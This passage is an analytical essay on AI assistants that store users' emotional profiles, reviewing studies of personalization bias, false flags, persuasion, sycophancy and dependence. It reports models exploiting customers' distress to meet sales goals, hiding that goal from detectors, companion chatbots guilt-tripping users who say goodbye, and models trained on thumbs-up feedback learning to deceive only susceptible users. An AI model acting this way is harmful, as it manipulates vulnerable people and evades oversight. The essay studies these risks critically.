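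Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested this at Amazon with questions like the one about Alfonso, from the same test. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the correct answer is joy. The researchers added a profile of the user to the model's instructions, as a memory feature would, and asked about Kevin again. The user's background shouldn't matter, since the question is about somebody else. To make sure, nine people reviewed all 42 questions, and the researchers removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background.

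Researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 profiles that differed in family, connections, money and opportunities. Adding a profile significantly changed the share of correct answers in 11 of the 15 models they tested, nearly always for the worse.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 77% |
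| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 70% | 69% |

With 33 questions left, each is worth about three percentage points. Some of the other models lost only a point or two, which hardly matters, but Llama's 20-point loss equals six or seven questions. GPT-OSS improved, while nearly all the other models that changed significantly got worse.

The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users was smaller, at most about five points among the models in the table. Six of the 15 models did significantly better with advantaged users, and one did so with disadvantaged users. When the researchers varied gender, age, religion and ethnicity instead, the direction of the gap depended on the model. Several models were less accurate with Muslim, non-binary or older users, but the small model Qwen 3 4B did better with Muslim and non-binary users than with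 the comparison group.

In a further experiment, closer to what assistants do, the researchers turned another test into requests for advice, such as "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?", and scored three models' choices against experts' rankings. The user's profile again affected the quality of the advice. Claude 3.7 gave significantly worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men.

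Relevant information about Petra could still help an assistant understand her. The main experiment tested judgements about third parties, so it shows that irrelevant information can distort a judgement, as irrelevant notes did in *PersistBench*. The profiles also described social background and contained no past feelings, so a note such as "User is an anxious person" could have a larger or smaller effect. But such a note is an obvious candidate for the same error. If Petra asks how her sister probably feels about a new job, the model might attribute Petra's anxiety to her sister.

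Training can reduce the problem. Fang and colleagues trained two small models to ignore irrelevant profiles, using only 500 examples. In one of them, a 5.5-point gap in favour of advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap in favour of disadvantaged users. The same model got somewhat worse at following instructions. This side effect is plausible, since a model trained to ignore information about a user may also ignore things the user wants it to remember.

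### How small errors add up

Suppose a company builds a distress detector that performs far better than the models in the social media study. It correctly identifies 90% of users who are distressed (its sensitivity) and 90% of users who are not (its specificity). Suppose also that 5% of users are distressed.

Out of 1,000 users, 50 are distressed and the detector flags 45 of them. Another 950 are not distressed, and it flags 95 of those by mistake. It has now flagged 140 people, and is right about 45:

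(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

About 32% of the flags are correct. Even a decent detector gets most flags wrong here because people who aren't distressed far outnumber those who are, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. If only 1% of users were distressed, about 8% of flags would be correct. OpenAI's safety summaries have the same problem, since they look for dangers much rarer than ordinary distress.

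The consequences depend on what the assistant does with the flag. If it asks Petra whether she's all right, the 95 mistaken questions do little harm and the 45 good ones may matter a great deal. If it writes "User is distressed" in a file, two-thirds of those entries are wrong.

Storing inferences lets software wait for a second flag, which can improve the odds that a flagged user is really distressed. If the detector's errors on two days were independent, and the distressed users were still distressed, about 81% of the people flagged twice would really be distressed. This is a serious argument for keeping some kind of record, but it fails when the errors repeat. Petra typed the same sentence three times in ten days, and a detector that misreads it on 3 March will probably misread it on 9 March and 12 March as well. Three flags would then be hardly more informative than one, but anyone who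 saw them would be much more confident that she was distressed.

Storage also lets mistakes accumulate. Assume there is a 2% chance that a session leaves behind a false note about the user's feelings, and that the sessions are independent. The chance of getting through 100 sessions without a false note is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Someone who uses an assistant once every weekday reaches 100 sessions in under five months. The chance of having had at least one false note passes 50% at the 35th session and reaches 87% by the 100th, when the average user has had two. Without storage, each of these mistakes would have affected only one conversation.

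The 2% is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. When Dash and colleagues counted real ChatGPT memories, 9% of the notes had weak support or none. At about 32 notes per person, that is nearly three doubtful notes each, although most of them had nothing to do with emotions.

The assumption that errors are independent is the weaker one. If software is less accurate for people with a particular dialect or disability, the false notes will be concentrated among them. Fewer than 87% of users would then have a false note, but some would have many, and improving average accuracy would help those users least.

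How long an assistant keeps emotional notes matters as much as how accurate they are. If it deleted each note after ten sessions, the chance of a user having a false one on file at any given time would be about 18%, even with the same detector.

### What the evidence rules out

The critique refutes any claim to read someone's inner state from a single signal, such as a facial expression, a shaky voice or one late-night sentence. "User is anxious about work" is such a claim if it rests only on "I can't face work again". A company could reasonably use that guess to choose a gentler reply, but it has no good grounds for storing it as a fact.

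The critique doesn't apply to a summary of what someone has said. "Petra wrote three times between 3 and 12 March that she couldn't face work" records what she wrote without inferring how she felt, and she can check it against her chats. Such a summary can still mislead, for instance by leaving out the cheerful messages she sent in the same week, but a reader with access to the chats could find that error. If Petra had written "I'm dreading the audit", the assistant could store that too, with much more confidence, because outside readers agree most with writers about feelings the writers state explicitly.

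Some claims fall between the two, such as "Petra has seemed more worried this month than last month." This is an inference, but it draws on many messages and compares her with her own past. Barrett and colleagues suggest that researchers could identify emotions better with this general approach, combining many weak signals and analysing each person separately. These signals include posture, tone of voice, heart activity, eye movements and the person's surroundings, recorded across many situations and times of day.

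### Would better accuracy answer the objection?

Greater accuracy would answer the objection that stored notes are often false. Petra would get fewer replies based on an anxiety she doesn't have, and people whom today's software misreads because of their dialect or disability would have less reason to fear it.

Other objections would get stronger if the software became more accurate. Suppose Petra has panic attacks before meetings and has told nobody. A wrong note about her is an annoyance she can dismiss, but an accurate one gives a company a fact she had decided to keep to herself. Because the fact is true, it is more useful to anyone who wants to influence her. She might also find it harder to argue with an assistant that is nearly always right, even when it is wrong.

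If reading Petra accurately requires following her closely for months, as the research on individuals suggests, a company would have to store records about her before it could learn whether its inferences were accurate enough to justify storing them. A law that allowed stored emotional inferences only above some level of accuracy would protect users from careless guesses, but it would also give companies a reason to collect more data.

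## Does a stored emotional profile help an assistant manipulate its user?

Manipulation influences people by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, whereas honest persuasion gives them reasons. Suppose Petra asks her assistant about income insurance. If it tells her that the cheaper policy pays out for only six months, it gives her a reason to buy the more expensive one. If it brings up the more expensive policy late at night, just after she has written that she can't face work, and adds that she'll sleep better once she has signed, it is using her state of mind to sell to her, even if the policy is a good one.

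The argument that an emotional profile makes this easier has four steps:

1. The profile shows when Petra is vulnerable, and what about.
2. The assistant can use this to choose its timing and wording.
3. The timing and wording change what she does.
4. The assistant's maker, or a business that pays it, profits from the change and so has little reason to prevent it.

*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes a hypothetical feedback loop in which a sponsor pays to reach someone through smart glasses, and the system tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction and adjusts its tactics. An assistant with memory could run the same loop over months, because a note that a user gave in after the third reminder would still be there the next time. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies forms of emotional manipulation, says manipulation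 is especially troubling when it is tailored to an individual, including by adapting over time.

### Knowing when someone is low

Advertisers were interested in people's moods well before assistants had memory. In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could work out from posts, photos and activity when teenagers and young adults in Australia and New Zealand felt "insecure" or "worthless", or needed "a confidence boost".

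Facebook called the article misleading. It said it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It also said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had skipped its usual review. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had passed such information to advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said her testimony was "divorced from reality".

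The case shows that Facebook staff had analysed young people's moods with marketers in mind, but not whether anyone ever sold to a teenager who was feeling low.

An assistant may hold information that is more useful for manipulation than what Facebook had. Dash and colleagues reproduced a ChatGPT note that records a user's fear of failure and the major career decisions that bring it on, which Facebook would have had to guess.

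An inaccurate emotional profile can still help an assistant manipulate its user. The hypothetical distress detector in the previous section was right about only 32% of the people it flagged, but it would be very useful for selling loans or sleeping tablets. Only 5% of all users in that example were distressed, so a seller who advertised only to flagged users would reach a distressed person more than six times as often as one who advertised to everyone. The people flagged by mistake would ignore the advertisement.

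### Salvi against Hackenburg

Whether personal information makes an AI system more persuasive is a separate matter, and two large experiments from 2025 seem to disagree about it.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debate lasted about ten minutes, against another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant moved toward the opponent's view were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than the human opponent 64% of the time.

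That comparison changes two things at once, since it sets a machine with personal data against a human without it. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the six facts isolates the effect of the data. The original article reported that this difference was also statistically significant, with P = 0.04. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and corrected the figure to 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Their best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to distinguish no effect from a doubling.

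Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had far more data. Their 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1. Instructing the model to give facts and evidence worked much better, raising the effect to 10.6 points. (The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.)

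The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 81% mostly reflects the difference between GPT-4 and human debaters, and after the correction Salvi's data are compatible with a small benefit from personalisation. Format may explain some of the remaining conflict. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument for each person could matter a lot. Hackenburg's models could present much more evidence, and the best of them made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, which left less for tailoring to add. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that results vary widely between studies, and suggests that the subject and the degree of interaction explain much of this variation.

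Neither experiment gave the model a long emotional profile. The models in Hackenburg's study received the participant's opinion on the issue and their reasons for it, and some also received or were trained on nine demographic and political details. None of this shows when someone is exhausted or what they are ashamed of. The study is strong evidence that personal information in general doesn't make models much more persuasive about politics, but it provides little evidence about whether "anxious about work" would help to sell Petra an insurance policy.

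### Closer tests

Several experiments from 2026 come nearer to Petra's situation, though each leaves out something important.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks of similar merit, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI framed the same evidence to suit their demographic details and values. In that group, 59% reconsidered their ranking, against 35% of the rest, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Participants did not rate the tailored AI as detectably more trustworthy, correct or likeable. They noticed the personalisation and said the AI had influenced them more, so noticing evidently wasn't enough to cancel the effect.

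Tailoring can also make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city, first on expert advice and then after talking to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and its explanations weren't tailored. Tailoring them to a person's job or hobbies made it less persuasive, and so did adding warmth, though the two together worked better than either alone.

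The contrast is probably partly due to the kind of information used. A person's values directly affect how much investment risk they want to take, whereas their hobby has nothing to do with flood barriers, and the assistant in that experiment made its attempt to connect the two obvious by announcing it. If that is right, feelings should be more useful to a persuader than hobbies, because they are often relevant to the decision. Petra's dread of work, for example, is highly relevant to whether she buys income insurance.

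One small experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), did use signs of emotion. A chatbot argued against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In half the conversations, it received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it. The researchers told participants about the sensing only halfway through the study. Before then, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across the whole study, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

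These differences are large, but the ordinary chatbot had neither the signals nor the instruction to adapt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the signals contributed. The adaptive version also asked fewer questions, and people may have found it more persuasive because it seemed more assertive. The signals lasted only as long as the conversation, so the experiment didn't test a stored profile.

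The closest test of a profile kept across sessions is *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) in which 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One group's AI received a growing summary of earlier conversations, another's received a persona based on a long questionnaire that included psychological scales, and a third's remembered nothing. At the end, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalised AI accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people whose AI remembered nothing. Those whose AI had the summary accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was an exploratory result that wasn't corrected for the number of comparisons, so it could easily be chance.

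On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the AI's advice than the group without personalisation. The AI with memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise are the more likely cause. By the last day, the gap had narrowed.

This is reassuring about ordinary personalisation over a working week. It is less informative about manipulation, because the AI was trying to give good advice and had no hidden aim.

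Researchers are already building systems that use memory to pursue a goal. *MERIT* (2026) describes one designed to persuade a particular persona over many conversations. It beat another memory method at advancing its goal in 51 of 75 comparisons, and human raters also gave it the best marks for consistency with the persona. These are judgements of dialogue quality, and they don't show that a real customer would have been persuaded.

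### Given a sales target

Most assistants will follow a commercial instruction to steer a customer, and many will use the customer's distress to do it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 540 everyday choices between two options. They first recorded which option a model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. In one case, an airline passenger who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

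To check whether the models were exploiting weakness rather than repeating whatever the customer had mentioned, the researchers paired each message with its opposite, such as "I feel very anxious about this" with a statement that the customer felt calm. They measured how much more often a sales goal led a model to use anxiety as leverage than to use calm. Across nine open models, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. For the newest Gemini model in the test, it was 19.4 and 21.6 points. Of the 15 models tested, 14 pushed the sales goal and 12 used distress or money trouble to do so. With anxious customers, the most common tactic was to present the purchase as emotional relief.

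The customers were invented and each sent only one message, so the test shows what models write but not whether anyone would buy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) ran experiments on policy, finance and health in three countries. The difference matters because, according to Jiang and colleagues' summary of that paper, a model's readiness to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

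The customer's distress was also in the message itself, whereas a profile would supply it from an earlier conversation. This may make little difference to the model, because it receives a stored note as text alongside the message. A model that uses "I feel very anxious about this" to sell something will probably use "User is anxious about work" the same way, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test that. An airline's chatbot would not normally have access to notes in Petra's ChatGPT account, so the risk is greatest when the company that holds the profile also has something to sell her or carries advertisements.

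Outsiders would have trouble proving that an assistant had manipulated its user. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector that could tell exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, using only the assistant's reply. But when they told the assistant to hide its goal and sound neutral, detectors trained only on openly pushy replies did little better than chance at telling whether a company had set a goal. Detectors also trained on replies with hidden goals did considerably better.

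### Who gains from a longer conversation?

Many makers of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

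On average, 37% of replies from five of the apps were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 16% hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

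The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could then leave or keep chatting.

| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time the person stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
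| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra activity, and enjoyment explained none of it. When people answered a manipulative reply, they repeated that they wanted to leave in three-quarters of the conversations the researchers read. A minute and a half is also too short to show dependence, which takes longer to develop and measure.

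In a further experiment, people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The needy reply and the arm-grabbing made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the hint of one more thing to say, which had held people longest, did not. A company that looked only at its own figures would therefore have a motive to use that tactic, because it would see a benefit and hardly any downside.

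The audit can't show that anyone at these companies asked for such replies, since a chatbot playing a devoted partner might produce clingy lines without being told to. The tactics also didn't depend on memory. The researchers used new accounts or fresh chats, and in another experiment the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A profile evidently isn't necessary for this kind of manipulation, but the researchers didn't test whether having one would make the manipulation stronger.

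### Manipulation that nobody ordered

Training a model to please users can also make it manipulative. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, rewarding replies that got a thumbs-up. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

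This was an early laboratory result with artificial users, but it suggests that a company could easily miss manipulation of susceptible users if it checked average behaviour or tried the model on a few hundred ordinary users. The experiment was not about memory, but a stored emotional profile might also make susceptible users easier to find.

Five months later, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It described a model that had become too agreeable in general, not one that singled out vulnerable users. It also said that memory sometimes made the effects worse, but that it had no evidence of this happening broadly.

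### Does memory make assistants agree too much?

Researchers have measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. It can weaken a person's judgement even when the assistant has no sales target. If Petra asks whether she was wrong to shout at a colleague, an assistant with a stored note about her anxiety may tell her what will make her feel better.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students and condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. They then gave several models ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

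Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time without a user profile, and adding one raised this by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. For the three models that became more sycophantic, providing the full chats had a much smaller effect than providing the profile. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause is the instruction to personalise that came with the profile. If so, companies could reduce the problem by rewording that instruction, without deleting the profiles.

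In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found that the note-taking itself was another cause. They wrote conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, stored them with three commercial memory systems, and later asked the model a question on which the belief would mislead it. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one 6% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation. When it had notes from the memory systems instead, it did so 18% to 41% of the time. On science questions, the rates were below 4%.

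Notes led to more sycophancy than full conversations because they left things out. Suppose Petra says that hiding a small mistake from an anxious customer is kinder than admitting it, and the assistant disagrees. A system that records only her side will store "User believes that hiding small mistakes is kind" and omit the objection. One of the three systems, Mem0, gave almost the same results whether or not the assistant had pushed back. When the user admitted the error, however, its sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. Storing the assistant's side as well, or a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy.

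The same experiments provide some evidence in favour of memory, because stored notes shift the model's answers towards correct beliefs as well as incorrect ones. When the user's stored belief was correct and the model had at first been wrong, the model switched to the right answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions.

These notes recorded beliefs, and Jain's profiles covered ordinary student life, so neither experiment isolated the effect of storing feelings. An emotional note could have a stronger effect, because a model trained to be kind may avoid upsetting a user who seems fragile. The effect could also be weaker, because a note like "User is anxious" contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

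### The missing experiment

Experiments have shown that models with a sales goal exploit distress a customer mentions, that manipulative replies to a goodbye can delay people who want to leave, and that some kinds of stored profile make some models more sycophantic. We can only infer that a stored emotional note would help a model sell as well as a fresh remark does, and that Petra would respond to it as the stock-pickers responded to arguments fitted to their values. Nobody has tested whether months of emotional notes make an assistant better at changing what a person does, or whether approaching people at their low moments works better than approaching them at random times.

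To test this properly, researchers would follow real users for several weeks. They would give the assistant a hidden aim and randomly assign it an accurate emotional profile of the user, a profile without feelings, or no profile. They would then measure what users bought or agreed to. The study would also have to be large, since Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of people to measure a small effect precisely.

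Ethics boards have good reason to refuse such a study, because it would mean deliberately exploiting distressed people. Wei and colleagues limited their hidden sensing to everyday opinions and excluded personal decisions about health, money and safety. A company with millions of profiles could run a similar study as a routine product test, with no obvious reason to publish the result. Regulators who want direct proof may therefore not get it for a long time.

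### The same note, used kindly

Defenders of memory can reply that an assistant needs information about a user's distress to avoid adding to it. If Petra's assistant has stored that she sleeps badly before audits, it can leave the insurance question until the morning or suggest that she talk to someone before signing. Without that information, it might accidentally press her at the worst moment.

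The sales experiment supports this up to a point. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the company's goal in 31% of replies when explicitly told to, but it was less likely to use a customer's situation against them if they were short of money. In one example, it was told to sell seat selection but advised a customer who was short of money not to buy it. So a model can use what it knows about a person's weakness to protect them.

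GPT-6.1-sol did better without treating vulnerable customers differently, because it hardly pushed anyone. It followed the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies under every kind of instruction. Petra would be safer with a model like that than with one that pushes customers in general but makes an exception for her, which works only if the software has information that she is struggling.

Protecting Petra also takes less information than exploiting her. A seller wants to know what she is afraid of, when the fear is worst and what has worked on her before. To hold back, the assistant needs at most an instruction such as "Don't offer this user products late at night", which Petra could write herself without mentioning her feelings. If she is upset in the current conversation, the assistant can go by what she says. A stored inference adds protection mainly on days when she is struggling and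 doesn't say so, which are also the days when it would be most useful to a seller.

Notes about a user's emotions can remain after the company's reasons for keeping them change. An assistant without advertising might record a user's worries only so that it can respond tactfully. If the company later starts selling advertisements, or another company buys it, the notes will still be there unless someone has deleted them.

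## Does an assistant that remembers feelings make people more dependent on it?

People can become dependent on an assistant even if it never tries to sell them anything. Dependence here means relying on an assistant for emotional support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other support. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening isn't necessarily dependent, any more than someone who phones her sister every evening. The habit becomes a worry if the user is miserable when she can't talk to ChatGPT, or if she has stopped turning to friends and family for support.

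### Why being remembered might matter

Suppose Petra opens a new chat in April and the assistant asks how the audit went. She likes being asked, and after saying it went fine, she adds that she has been snapping at her partner, which she hadn't meant to mention. The assistant stores that too and can ask about it next time. By autumn, it has a record of her year that nobody else has. To switch to another assistant or confide in a new friend, she would have to explain everything from the beginning.

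The argument that an assistant that remembers feelings makes people more dependent on it draws partly on social penetration theory, which holds that human relationships deepen as people tell each other more, and more personal, things. The rest of the argument resembles one in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), which argues that casual early use of AI for emotional support makes later use more likely, and that companies' interest in time spent and return visits adds to the effect. Even *ZifaMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI companions, warns that better memory can intensify dependency.

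*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 students who talked to a voice agent with memory for about five minutes a day over ten days. When a student felt better remembered in one session, they tended to feel more comfortable discussing personal matters in the next, by about 0.17 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of feeling remembered. One student said that after the agent forgot their cat's name, they stopped trying to build a relationship with it and used it for speaking practice.

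The evidence is thin, because every student had an agent with memory and nobody was randomly assigned to feel remembered. Enjoying one session also predicted feeling remembered in the next, so enjoyment may partly cause the feeling of being remembered. The score for that feeling averaged two ratings, one of which was whether the agent "understands me", so it can't separate being remembered from being known, and the theory needs to explain how one leads to the other.

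### A month with ChatGPT

The best-known research on dependence is a pair of studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), asked American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 who completed the study and followed its rules.

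The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own topics. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

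Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms other parts of life). The researchers adapted the dependence questions from a scale about relationships between people. These questions covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

| Comparison | Did the researchers randomise it? | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
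|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice rather than text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal rather than free topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (one standard deviation) | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are all small, but people who discussed personal matters every day ended up slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

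The first three rows are also more open to bias than a randomised comparison usually is, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent. The type of chatbot affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who talks to the text chatbot for five minutes, which is longer than usual, may differ from someone who talks to the expressive voice for five minutes, which is shorter than usual, so the adjustment partly undoes the randomisation. When the researchers allowed the effect of voice to vary with time spent, its advantages shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

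People usually quote the result in the last row. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. But they chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk more, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence for the second explanation. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, though the correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use.

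*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes this trial among its studies and concludes that such support shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose to receive it. A person who becomes more willing to confide in an AI isn't necessarily dependent on one, though that willingness would make dependence easier.

Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT's memory turned on, so the trial can't show whether memory contributed to any of this. Phang and colleagues suggest a future study in which some people must personalise their assistant and others must not.

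### Three million conversations

The second study looked at ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Phang and colleagues ran several automated checks on each of just over 3 million conversations, for a total of about 36 million checks. Summaries often misdescribe this as an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. In each check, a language model judged whether a conversation contained a particular sign, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, and no human read the conversations.

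The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users showed every sign more often. But among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most showed a given sign rarely or never, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs mostly stayed level or became less common, though they increased in a minority of users.

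These findings were observational, so Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether a user whose conversations became more emotional was responding to the chatbot or to events in their life.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users early that year, so 0.15% would be about 600,000 people. The estimate is rough because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

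If dependence is concentrated in such a small group, an experiment on a thousand ordinary adults would include one or two of them.

### Turning memory on and off

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised whether the AI had memory. They work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In their main trial, about 2,000 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

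The researchers randomly assigned three features of these conversations. The first was how strongly the model's replies invited friendship, which they controlled with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added at varying strengths to the model's internal calculations. At one extreme the replies were cold and formal, and at the other they were chatty and included claims of personal experiences. The second was the subject, either the user's emotional life or British policy. The third was memory. For 999 people the model received summaries of earlier conversations, including the emotions the person had expressed, and for 997 it received none.

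Compared with the cold versions, the friendly ones raised people's sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, their feeling of being understood by 10, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 6. People also found the friendly versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimate that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one. The classification is broad, because it includes anyone whose estimated sadness was rising and enjoyment falling, however slightly.

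Memory had a much smaller effect than friendliness. People did notice it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their conversations, people whose AI had memory gave an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Memory made people see the AI as slightly more like a friend, adding 3 points compared with 14 for friendliness. It had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, or on their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null, apart from an improvement in some measures of the relationship.

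Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did. A warm assistant can evidently seem to know someone without storing anything, so a ban on emotional profiles might leave much of its appeal intact.

The Google DeepMind trial described in the previous section also compared groups with and without memory. Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt closer to the AI each day, but memory made no difference to this or to how much people thought they had disclosed. A count of what they actually disclosed rose faster with memory, which fits the theory, but this result was exploratory. The average difference, 3.3 disclosures against 3.0, just missed statistical significance.

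After five days, people in both of these groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start. If the chatbot caused this, it didn't need memory to do so.

### What the two trials could have missed

These are the best tests so far, and they suggest that memory does not make the average person dependent within a month. They are less conclusive about whether a stored emotional profile does.

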